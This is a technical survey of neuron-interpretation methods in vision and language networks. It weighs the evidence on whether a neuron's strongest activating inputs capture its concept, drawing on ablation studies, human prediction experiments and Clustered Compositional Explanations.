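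The choice of $k$ matters more for this neuron than the NeurFlow test suggests. If tiny differences break the ties within each group, the top 5 images (Interpreto's default) and the top 15 (Hernandez and colleagues) show only snow. The top 50 (Cao and colleagues) contain 40 snow images and 10 dog images. The top 100 (Oikarinen and Weng) contain 40 snow images and 60 dog images, so the label could be either snow or dog.

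The dogs' share of the total activation does not establish that this is a dog neuron. Half of the total comes from a faint response to all the other images, which may mean nothing. If we subtract that background of 0.3 from every image, the dogs' share of what remains rises to 86 per cent. But the shares also depend on the mix of pictures. With 600 snow pictures and 40 dog pictures, the same neuron would get 65 per cent of its activation from snow and 2 per cent from dogs. With either mix, a snow picture activates it more than twice as strongly as a dog picture. Summed activation also doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the network's output, which depends on how later layers use an activation of 4 or 9. The example does show that the label "snow" leaves out a response that is regular, easy to name and, in this dataset, fifteen times as common as the response to snow.

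### Two senses of "distributed"

Cao and colleagues use "distributed" to describe activation patterns in which a single neuron responds at many different strengths. They cite La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, whose main hypothesis is that neurons recognise different concepts at different activation levels.

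Barez and colleagues trace an older use of the word to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others on how a network can represent one concept across many neurons. A common explanation today is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, so the concepts have to share neurons. This sharing would also make individual neurons polysemantic, but Barez and colleagues stress that the hypothesis remains unproven in large language models and that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

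Either kind of spread can occur without the other. A neuron might respond only to snow, at every activation strength, while fifty other neurons in its layer also respond to snow. Or the invented neuron might be the only one in its layer that responds to dogs, and do so only at middling strength. Addressing both kinds of spread therefore requires a description of each neuron's whole range and a list of the neurons that share each concept, because neither can be inferred from the other.

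If concepts are spread across several neurons, single neurons may not be worth describing. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer. They rotated the layer's activations at random, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent. Individual neurons in that layer therefore match nameable concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do, at least as judged by their strongest 0.5 per cent of activations. The follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, adds that the method cannot identify a group of units that represents a concept jointly.

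A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. NeurFlow addresses this by grouping neurons, and sparse autoencoders address it by replacing neurons with learned directions, but both approaches still define a concept by its top-activating inputs. NeurFlow forms its groups from each neuron's top 50 patches, and the labels on Neuronpedia come from each feature's top-activating tokens.

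## How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that very little of a neuron's effect comes from its top 15 or 100 inputs, so a list of those inputs leaves out most of what matters about the neuron. The finding also counts against their own earlier method, CLIP-Dissect.

Set out in steps, the argument against the top-k definition runs like this:

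1. A neuron's concept should account for what the neuron does in the network.
2. Most of what the neuron does happens on inputs outside its top-k set.
3. So the top-k set does not give the neuron's concept.

Researchers can test which inputs a neuron's effects come from, but no experiment can settle whether a concept has to account for those effects, because that depends on what people want the word "concept" to cover.

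### Impact and Top Impact

Oikarinen and Weng ablate an image classifier's neurons one at a time, setting each to zero. They define the impact of neuron $k$ on an image $x$ as the average of an accuracy term and a loss term:

$$I_k(x) = \frac{A_k(x) + B_k(x)}{2}$$

Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the intact classifier gets the image right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let $c_{-k}(x)$ be the same for the classifier without neuron $k$. With $D$ as the set of all the images tested, the accuracy term is

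$$A_k(x) = \frac{c(x) - c_{-k}(x)}{\sum_{z \in D} c(z)}$$

The numerator is 1 if the classifier gets the image right only with the neuron, $-1$ if it gets the image right only without the neuron, and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of images the intact classifier gets right.

The loss term has the same form, with $\ell(x)$ as the intact classifier's loss on the image and $\ell_{-k}(x)$ as its loss without the neuron:

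$$B_k(x) = \frac{\ell_{-k}(x) - \ell(x)}{\sum_{z \in D} \ell(z)}$$

The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. Oikarinen and Weng first recalibrate the classifier's confidence. A neuron's impact is positive when removing it raises the loss, which means the neuron helped on that image.

To find out how much of this comes from the strongest inputs, they sort the images from highest activation to lowest, writing $x_{(i)}$ for the image in place $i$ and $n$ for the number of images, and define Top Impact:

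$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{|I_k(x_{(1)})| + \dots + |I_k(x_{(\beta n)})|}{|I_k(x_{(1)})| + \dots + |I_k(x_{(n)})|}$$

The number $\beta$ is the fraction of images taken from the top of the ranking. If every image mattered equally to a neuron, $TI_k(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. Because of the absolute value bars, harmful and helpful effects of the same size count equally.

They ran this on each channel of ResNet-50 separately, using the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, ranked by the mean of the channel's activation map. The averages were as follows:

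| Strongest images | Conv 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15) | 0.054% | 0.084% | 0.110% | 0.268% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 0.2% (100) | 0.319% | 0.454% | 0.574% | 1.369% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 2% (1,000) | 2.743% | 3.526% | 4.160% | 8.654% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 10% (5,000) | 12.42% | 14.80% | 16.53% | 28.28% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 50% (25,000) | 55.23% | 59.49% | 62.08% | 76.85% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

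The 15 images that MILAN uses account for about 0.25% of the average channel's impact, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for about 1.5%. Raising $k$ does not solve this in practice, because covering half of the impact would require looking at between 5,000 and about 13,000 images per channel.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron's impact as "distributed quite evenly across all inputs". Their own numbers don't bear this out. Subtracting each row of the table from the next gives the impact of each band of images separately:

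| Place in the ranking | Share of images | Share of impact | Impact per image (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| 16 to 100 | 0.17% | 1.26% | 7.4 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.70% | 4.8 |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 8% | 21.20% | 2.7 |
| 5,001 to 25,000 | 40% | 46.04% | 1.2 |
| 25,001 to 50,000 | 50% | 22.54% | 0.45 |

An image in the top 15 has about nineteen times the effect of an average image in the weaker half. The strongest inputs are therefore the most important individually, and they are a good choice for anyone who has time to examine only 15 images. But they account for a small share of the total effect because there are so few of them. Nearly half of the total comes from images ranked 5,001 to 25,000, which none of these methods use.

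The layers also differ. In the first convolution, the top 15 images carry 1.8 times the impact they would if it were spread evenly across all images. In layer 4, they carry more than ten times as much as they would under an even spread. One would expect this if early channels respond to edges and colours, which nearly every photograph contains, and late channels respond to objects, which most photographs lack. The last column is weighted towards the late layers because layer 4 outputs 2,048 channels and the first convolution only 64. Even in layer 4, 60 per cent of the impact lies outside the top 5,000 images.

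### Masking one range at a time

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* uses a different test. It divides each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm, masks one range at a time in the last layer before the classifier, and counts how often the network's prediction changes. La Rosa, one of its co-authors, explains the reasoning more fully in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024). If a network recognised things only by its highest activations, masking those should change many more predictions than masking lower ones.

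| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.90% |
| Range 3 | 12.29% |
| Range 4 | 11.62% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.79% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

La Rosa concludes that the network uses the full spectrum of activations. The figures do rule out the view that only the strongest activations matter, but they are less useful for working out each range's share of the effect, because the ranges differ in size. Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones in such a layer, so the lower ranges probably hold many times more activations than the top 0.5 per cent. Yet masking the top 0.5 per cent changes as many predictions as masking all of range 2, so the strongest activations again seem to have the largest effect per activation. Masking all of range 5, which includes the top 0.5 per cent, changes less than one percentage point more of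 the predictions than masking the top 0.5 per cent alone.

Changes of this size are probably too large to come from a single neuron, so the test seems to describe a layer as a whole. Some of the changed predictions may also result from the unusual activation pattern that masking a middle range can create. La Rosa et al. observe that a neuron's lower activations tend to surround the object that its highest activations pick out. Masking a middle range could therefore remove a ring from an activation map and leave the peak intact, a pattern that would rarely reach the classifier otherwise.

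A large effect outside the top-k set does not by itself show that a concept is missing, because activations can evidently affect a network's output without standing for anything that people could name. When La Rosa and his co-authors searched for labels for each activation range in ResNet18, 93 per cent of the labels for the lowest range were generic ones such as "black or blue or grey". The same search gives labels of this kind to untrained networks. Yet masking the lowest range changed three-quarters as many predictions as masking the top 0.5 per cent.

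### Noise and zeroing

Top Impact may exaggerate the role of weaker inputs. On most images, removing one channel out of hundreds probably raises or lowers the loss slightly for reasons unrelated to what the image shows. Many of these small changes would cancel if they kept their signs, but taking absolute values makes them all add up, and tens of thousands of them can outweigh a hundred large effects.

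The accuracy term makes this worse. A prediction that flips between right and wrong contributes one divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. For the loss term to contribute as much, the image's loss would have to change by more than the network's average loss per image. An image on which two classes are almost tied can therefore count heavily even if the neuron changes the class scores only slightly. Keeping the signs would not be a good remedy, because helpful and harmful effects could cancel and leave a total impact near zero, which would make an input's share of that total meaningless.

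The table gives a rough limit on how much noise could distort these shares. If noise adds the same amount of impact to every image, that amount cannot exceed the average for the weaker half of the ranking, which is 0.45 on the scale above. Subtracting 0.45 from every image raises the share of the top 15 from 0.26 to 0.45 per cent, that of the top 100 from 1.5 to 2.6 per cent, and that of the top tenth from 31 to 49 per cent. Such noise could therefore matter to someone willing to study 5,000 images, but it would barely weaken the case against $k = 15$ or $k = 100$.

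Replacing a neuron's activation with zero is open to a similar objection. Zero is an ordinary value for the many neurons that are often inactive. But if a neuron never falls to zero on real images, zeroing it puts the network in a state that training did not prepare it for, and any resulting damage counts as the neuron's impact.

The invented snow-and-dog neuron shows how much the replacement value matters. For simplicity, this example assumes that the effect on the output is proportional to the change in activation. If the activation is replaced with zero, the faint responses of 0.3 to all the other images account for half of the total effect, and the top 15 snow images account for 2.4 per cent. If it is replaced with its mean, about 0.56, the other images still account for half, because deviations above and below a mean always balance. If it is replaced with 0.3, the neuron's usual value,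 the other images account for none of the effect and the top 15 for 5 per cent. The replacement value can therefore determine whether faint responses appear to matter, but the top 15 images account for only a small share of the effect with any of the three. Oikarinen and Weng use zeroing for the Top Impact figures, though later in the same paper they use the mean as a baseline for scoring descriptions.

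These measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and all come from convolutional networks, so they are weak evidence about transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Oikarinen and Weng scored descriptions of neurons in vision transformers, where, unlike in convolutional networks, neurons seemed to be either clearly about one thing or very hard to interpret. In two of the models, 5 to 7 per cent of neurons never had an activation above 0.01 on any probing image. A neuron that is clearly about one thing might have a much higher Top Impact than a typical ResNet-50 channel. Top Impact would need some adjustment for language models, because a neuron's activation at one token can affect the predictions at every later token.

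### Replacing the strongest inputs

Further training can change a neuron's top-k set with little effect on the network's accuracy, which should be hard if the set captured what the neuron contributes. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed this in AlexNet in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*. For the fifth-layer convolutional channels shown in the paper, other images, often of quite different things, largely replaced the original top images, while the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, goldfish pictures took some or all of the top ten places for many channels.

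The rest of the ranking changed less. Nanfack and colleagues compared each channel's ordering of a large set of images before and after they pushed down the original top images, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlations for AlexNet's five convolutional layers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so roughly 76 to 84 per cent of image pairs kept their order. A few channels had correlations close to zero, which means their new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones. The other channels kept most of their ordering, but a person who looked only at the top images would conclude that the neuron's meaning had changed.

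The experiment shows that two networks can classify images about equally well while the same channel gets a very different label in each. This is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on labels to audit a network someone else supplied. The experiment doesn't show that the original top images were unimportant to the original network, because the further training changed the weights, and other parts of the network could have compensated for whatever those images had contributed. It therefore supports the causal argument less strongly than it may appear to.

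Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, altered the probing images rather than the network. In their tests of Network Dissection and MILAN, faint random noise could change the concept assigned to up to 28 per cent of neurons in the deeper layers. The top-k cutoff may not be the cause. Network Dissection gives a neuron the best-scoring label, so when two labels score almost the same, a tiny disturbance can change which one is chosen. A method that used the whole range of activations but kept only one label could have the same problem. Oikarinen and Weng cite both sets of results in favour of describing the whole range, though they only hope that such descriptions will be harder to manipulate.

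### Detecting and influencing

A defender of the top-k definition can accept every figure so far and still reject the argument, because a concept is what a neuron detects, and a detector may have many other effects. A smoke alarm uses nearly all its lifetime electricity in ordinary air, but it is still a detector of smoke. The generic labels in La Rosa's lowest range fit this reply well, since those activations affect the output but do not seem to detect anything in particular.

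The reply is much less convincing for middling activations. The later layers of a network receive an activation of 4 just as they receive one of 9, whereas an alarm stays silent below its threshold. The invented neuron responds to dogs as regularly as it responds to snow, so the defender needs a reason to say that it detects snow and that its response to dogs is a side effect. The choice of $k$ doesn't justify that distinction, because researchers choose $k$ to suit the people or models who read the examples. In ResNet-50, the images ranked 101 to 5,000 carry about 30 per cent of the impact, at three times the average effect per image, and it is hard to see why all of that should count as a side effect.

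How complete a description needs to be also depends on its purpose. Someone planning to delete a neuron, or checking that a classifier does not rely on a person's sex, needs to know everything the neuron does. Someone who wants a rough index of what a network can recognise may need only the strongest inputs. Hernandez and colleagues and OpenAI claimed little more than this for their descriptions, so the argument applies mainly to readers who treat a short label as a full account of the neuron.

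The conclusion also depends on how the concept is defined. If the concept is a set of 15 images, it leaves out 99.7 per cent of the average ResNet-50 channel's impact, but most researchers mean the property that the images share, which other images can have too. Suppose that a channel's top 1,000 images all show snow. The description "snow", based on the top 15, would then cover about 10 per cent of the impact, some forty times what those 15 images account for. It would cover more if snow images continued further down the ranking. Top Impact cannot distinguish this channel from one whose top 15 images show snow and whose next 985 show dogs, because it uses only an image's rank and its effect on the output. If the concept is a shared property, the argument works only if the weaker inputs show something different from the stronger ones.

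## Whether weaker activations carry a different meaning

If the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly all show snow, images that activate it half as strongly may show snow too, but less of it, such as a dusting on a roof or a distant ski slope. In that case, weaker activations carry the same concept, and a label based on the top 15 images also fits the weaker ones.

The weaker images may instead share some other property, as the dog pictures do for the invented neuron. In that case, weaker activations carry a different concept, and the label "snow" is incomplete. Oikarinen and Weng describe a real neuron of this kind in ResNet-50, which responds to snow and dogs.

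Alternatively, the weaker images may have no more in common than random photographs, in which case the weaker activations carry no concept. They may be noise, interference from concepts that share the neuron, or what La Rosa et al. call unspecialised activations. The label "snow" then leaves out nothing that a person could name, but it misleads anyone who takes every activation of the neuron as a sign of snow.

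A single neuron can do all of these things at different strengths. For a concept that simply fades, the best example is a neuron that responds to curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, sampled images at different levels of its activation. The strongest images have clean curves, and the weaker ones have curves that are too flat or tilted the wrong way. Near zero, many of the images are just straight lines. The neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, and its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so most of them are weak. (In any such distribution, 63 per cent of values lie below the mean and only 5 per cent exceed three times the mean.)

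Other cases are harder to classify because whether the meaning differs depends partly on how broad a description researchers will accept, and a broad enough description can cover almost anything. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that fires for Donald Trump and, more weakly, for Mike Pence. Pence is a different concept if the neuron's concept is "Trump", but a weaker instance of the same concept if it is "the first Trump administration".

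### Why a noisy detector looks purest at the top

The top-k set alone cannot separate these hypotheses, because a neuron's strongest inputs can all show one thing even if most of its activity has little to do with it. Bayes' rule explains why. Let $c$ mean that an image shows the concept, and let $a$ be the neuron's activation on that image. Then

$$\frac{P(c \mid a)}{P(\neg c \mid a)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)} \times \frac{p(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid \neg c)}$$

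The left side gives the odds that an image with activation $a$ shows the concept. The term $P(c)/P(\neg c)$ on the right measures how common the concept is in the probing dataset. The remaining term, the likelihood ratio, compares how often images with and without the concept produce that activation.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a million images show snow. On all the others the neuron's activation is pure noise, a normal distribution (bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Snow raises the mean to 2. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{2a-2}$, which is 1 at an activation of 1, about 55 at 3 and about 3,000 at 5. It has to overcome odds of 99 to 1 against snow, and it does so only near the top:

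| Activation | Images with snow | Images without snow | Share with snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 14 | fewer than 1 | 98% |
| 4 to 5 | 214 | 31 | 87% |
| 3 to 4 | 1,359 | 1,305 | 51% |
| 2 to 3 | 3,413 | 21,186 | 14% |
| 1 to 2 | 3,413 | 134,546 | 2.5% |
| Below 1 | 1,587 | 832,931 | 0.2% |

Almost all of the neuron's top 15 images show snow, but only 18 per cent of the images that activate it above 2 do. Most snow images are also missing from the top, since only about one in 740 of them activates the neuron above 5.

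This neuron responds to exactly one concept, yet most of the images that activate it moderately show something else. A researcher who finds few snow images at moderate activation therefore has not yet found a different concept. For that, the other images would also have to share something that images in general do not.

The highest activations contain the largest share of images showing the concept only if the likelihood ratio keeps rising with activation, which isn't guaranteed. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2, about 6,100 images without snow would exceed 5, far outnumbering the 14 snow images. A coherent top-k set is therefore some evidence that the neuron responds to the concept, but very weak evidence about what the neuron usually fires on.

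To find out whether weaker activations carry a different meaning, someone has to label images from the neuron's whole activation range. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* to plot conditional probabilities for several neurons, including the Trump neuron. Researchers have since run interval studies of sparse autoencoder features.

### What people can predict from the strongest images

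If a neuron's weaker activations carry the same concept as its strongest ones, people who have seen the images that activate it most should be able to predict how it responds to images that activate it less. Researchers have tested part of this prediction.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine photographs that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine at the opposite extreme, then asked them which of two new photographs activated it more. Ten people got 92 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. They got 82 per cent right when the reference images were synthetic and optimised to activate the channel. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

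The two new photographs also came from the extremes of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues chose them to measure the best possible performance, and they warn that the results may not hold for less extreme images. The 92 per cent therefore measures how well people can tell images at the very top from images at the very bottom.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a larger version on nine networks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on all of them, and newer networks did no better than GoogLeNet. The researchers then made the task harder for ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained version of it. The reference images stayed at the extremes of activation, but the photographs people had to compare came from the 99th, then the 95th, then the 85th percentile (and, it seems, from matching points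 at the bottom). Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and fell nearly to chance with synthetic reference images. Neurons that people had understood well in the easy version were not reliably understandable in the harder one.

The photographs came from ImageNet's training set of more than a million images, so over 10,000 images activate the neuron more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. People were already having trouble at activations far above the middle of the range.

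Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a neuron's activations had separate peaks for different kinds of behaviour, the reference images might come from one peak and the test images from another. They found a single peak that tapers smoothly, and concluded that both sets of images should belong to the same kind of behaviour. This is not very convincing, because a second concept need not produce a second peak. Two normal distributions of equal size and spread merge into one peak if their means are within two standard deviations of each other, and a concept that appears in 0.4 per cent of images would barely show in a histogram. Also, their plots are of 15 neurons from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder task.

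The drop doesn't establish a different concept either, because the noisy snow detector would also produce a drop. Its 99th percentile is at an activation of about 2.5, where only 16 per cent of images show snow. Someone who had correctly identified the concept as snow would recognise it in those images and guess on the rest, scoring about 58 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent at the extremes.

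A better test, which neither team tried, would also take the reference images from the middle of the activation range. If people did much better with these than with the strongest images, mid-range activations would have a concept of their own. If people did badly with both, there is probably no such concept. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a human study of sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers, with 377 participants in the final analysis. Four foundation models, including CLIP and DINOv3, were consistently less interpretable than supervised models of the same size.

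### The middle range of output neurons

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2025) studied mid-range activations directly in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They examined output neurons, each of which represents one class. An output neuron's activation, called a logit, is the network's raw score for that class.

O'Mahony and colleagues' first experiment used DSprites, a set of small images that each contain one white square, oval or heart on a black background. They trained a network to name the shape but biased the training data so that position was a clue. In 40 per cent of the data, squares were always on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. Positions in the rest were random, so the clue held for about 60 per cent of images overall. The network learned something from this clue. When the researchers sorted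 test images by horizontal position, they found bands of images that the network represented similarly, and these bands were absent when they trained on unbiased data.

They then ranked images by the logit for "square". The six highest were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. Of six images sampled from around the point where the logit changes sign, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. In this part of the range, another shape on the left can score about as high as a square elsewhere.

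Six images are very few, but the paper reports the same pattern at other levels of bias. The result is also a little odd, because if position simply added to the score, the highest-scoring images should have been squares on the left. Perhaps position matters mainly when the evidence about shape is weak. If so, the highest-scoring images are the least likely to show its effect.

O'Mahony and colleagues turned this into a method for repairing classifiers, called MID (Modifying with logit Intercept Data). One of their tests used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the network has to sort into blonde and non-blonde. Blonde men make up about 1 per cent of the training images, so the network can use gender as a shortcut. The method has four steps:

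1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. For each class, rank the training images by logit and keep those near zero. For CelebA this left 3,839 images out of 162,770.
3. Remove images with doubtful labels, then cluster the rest by their activations in the layer before the output. A separate model, asked whether each person was blonde, disputed 1,679 labels. A person looked at 50 images from each of the three clusters that remained. One contained odd lighting and other unusual pictures, and another contained women with hair between blonde and brown. The third contained clearly blonde people with short hair, large chins or other features associated with men.
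4. Retrain only the final layer, using the cluster on which the network has no good excuse for doing badly (here, the blonde people with masculine features) and some random training images.

The other test, Waterbirds, consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most land birds over land and most water birds over water. The main measure for both datasets is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and misleading attribute.

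| Method | Uses labels for the misleading attribute | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 68.4% | 98.1% | 47.8% | 95.4% |
| GEORGE | No | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| MID | No | 87.8% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Just Train Twice | For validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | For validation | 89.0% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

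These are large gains over ordinary training, though mean accuracy on CelebA falls by 4.5 percentage points. Much of the improvement seems to come from the choice of range. When O'Mahony and colleagues clustered all of CelebA without filtering by logit, no cluster revealed the bias. MID relies on a person to recognise the bias in a cluster, which is a form of supervision even if nobody labels individual images.

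It is less clear what the results imply about neurons in general. For an output neuron, a middling activation roughly means an uncertain prediction. The network misclassified 30 per cent of the CelebA training images with activations near zero, compared with 1.3 per cent overall, and these images accounted for 1,137 of its 2,063 training errors. So MID could be described as a way to find difficult images, without reference to what a neuron's middle range means. Just Train Twice, which selects images with high loss in a first round of training, gets similar worst-group results. As far as anyone knows, a middling activation in a hidden neuron doesn't indicate uncertainty. O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work.

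Still, the experiments show that the neuron's top-k images illustrated its class correctly but gave no sign of the shortcut, which someone checking the classifier would most want to know about.

### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) raised a further problem for hidden neurons in language models in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018, and recorded the 768 values that represent each sentence in the final layer. The sentences came from Quora questions, two selections of Wikipedia text and online novels.

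Neuron 221 appeared to have a clear meaning in each collection of text. The Quora sentences that activated it most strongly were questions about what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia selections, the top sentences began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections could easily have been confident in a wrong label.

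Other neurons showed the same effect. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron sets, against 14 per cent of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Random directions, which mix all 768 values, did as well as neurons, at 82 per cent. In AlexNet, by contrast, Bau and colleagues lost most of their concept detectors when they rotated a layer at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the BERT result mostly to how the model arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar values, so those close to the sentence furthest along a direction tend to rank high too. The top ten will then look coherent even if the direction encodes nothing in particular. The four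 collections also occupy separate regions, so a different cluster lies furthest out in each. Annotators also contributed, with the most generous finding almost three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two collections, the ranges of activation overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron less than any of the ten from the other. This is mainly a warning about probing datasets, but it also bears on weaker activations. Pooling the two collections would push the weaker ten out of the top-k set, even though they may have a clear pattern of their own. That looks like a different concept at a lower strength, but the clustering of similar sentences could produce the same appearance in a neuron that encodes neither concept.

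Bolukbasi and colleagues also examined the whole range by sorting sentences into fifths by activation and counting how often common words appeared in each fifth. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across all five for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. A concept that fades gradually would produce steady changes like these. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs changed steadily in all four collections, although that is still far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent. The most frequent words in these pairs were ones like "can", "is" and "that", which a reader would be unlikely to pick out from ten sentences. Some BERT neurons may therefore carry a real signal across the whole range that is very hard to see in the top activations alone.

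### Negative activations

A top-k set also never includes a neuron's most negative activations. In many image networks, a step called ReLU changes negative values to zero before passing them to later layers. Before that step, the curve neuron's mean value is about −200, so most inputs give it a negative value.

These values are often interpretable, as Cammarata found while working on *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an early guide to picturing what neurons respond to, shows one neuron's minimum and slightly negative examples beside its slightly positive and maximum ones. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people tended to predict activations better when they saw the least activating images as well as the most activating ones, and three participants said the least activating images had been important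 to their decisions.

Negative values before a ReLU can help a person understand a neuron, but they don't affect the network's output, because later layers receive the same zero whether the value was −5 or −500. Leaving them out of the description is therefore fairly harmless. Leaving them out is more serious for neurons without a ReLU, such as those in BERT's final layer, whose values mostly fall between −1 and 1. In the novels, word frequency rose steadily with activation in 13.4 per cent of the neuron-word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues counted, and fell steadily in 13.6 per cent. A word that gets rarer as activation rises is more common towards the negative end, so by this measure the bottom of the range is as informative as the top. Adding the $k$ lowest inputs to the description would take almost no extra work, since the researcher has already ranked the inputs.

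## A separate formula for each activation range

If a neuron's weaker activations can represent their own concept, one remedy is to describe them separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides a neuron's activations into ranges and gives each range its own logical formula, such as "water AND NOT blue". The neuron's concept is then the whole set of formulas.

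### From one label to a set of formulas

The method extends two earlier ones. Network Dissection assigns each neuron the one labelled concept that has the highest IoU with the neuron's top 0.5 per cent of activations. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the same threshold and score for image networks but replaces the single concept with a formula that joins several concepts by AND, OR and NOT.

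Network Dissection labels one neuron in ResNet18, a network trained to recognise scenes, "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reaches 0.12, and one of ten reaches 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some of that gain comes from length alone, because a longer formula has more ways to fit the same regions.

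Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They treated a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, so a single formula had to cover its whole positive range. One formula centres on pairs in which the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not. This approach avoids focusing narrowly on top activations, but it treats activations of 0.1 and 30 as the same.

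Clustered Compositional Explanations keeps the formulas and uses several ranges. Let $\mathrm{IoU}(L,\tau_i,\tau_j)$ be the same score as before, computed between the regions where the formula $L$ holds and the regions where the neuron's activation lies between $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$. With $T$ as the set of ranges and $\mathcal{L}^n$ as the set of formulas with at most $n$ concepts, the concept of the neuron is

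$$\left\{ \underset{L \in \mathcal{L}^n}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{IoU}(L,\tau_i,\tau_j) \ :\ [\tau_i,\tau_j] \in T \right\}$$

If $T$ contains only the range from the top 0.5 per cent threshold upwards, this is the method Mu and Andreas used for images. If $n$ is also 1, it is Network Dissection.

### Finding the ranges and the formulas

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Enlarge the neuron's activation maps to the size of the images and collect all the non-zero activations.
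2. Divide these values into five groups with K-means, a clustering algorithm that keeps the values in each group close to the group's average. The lowest and highest values in a group are the ends of a range.
3. For each range, mark the regions of every image where the activation falls inside it.
4. Search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with those regions.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco preferred clustering to slices of equal size because a slice could split a concept's regions between two ranges. They settled on five groups after trying ten and fifteen. With more groups, the scores fell slightly and fewer than about 30 per cent of the labels were new.

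The search is the step that takes the most computation. The version of the Broden dataset used for these searches has 1,198 concepts. With three ways of joining them (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. A beam search avoids scoring most of them. It scores every single concept, keeps the best ten, extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the best five results, and extends those in turn. It still computed the exact IoU of 39,656 formulas for an average neuron, which took more than an hour for one range.

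La Rosa and his co-authors cut that number to 129, and the time to less than two minutes, with a heuristic that calculates an upper limit on a formula's IoU without comparing the masks pixel by pixel. For "A OR B", the overlap with the active region cannot exceed A's overlap plus B's overlap, or the size of the active region. For "A AND B", it cannot exceed the smaller of the two overlaps. The heuristic also needs a lower limit on the area that the formula covers. It gets this from two rectangles per concept in each image, the smallest one that encloses the concept and the largest one that fits inside it, which together limit how far two concepts can overlap. If a formula's upper limit is below the best score found so far, the search can safely skip it. A version of the heuristic without the rectangles had to compute 5,990 scores.

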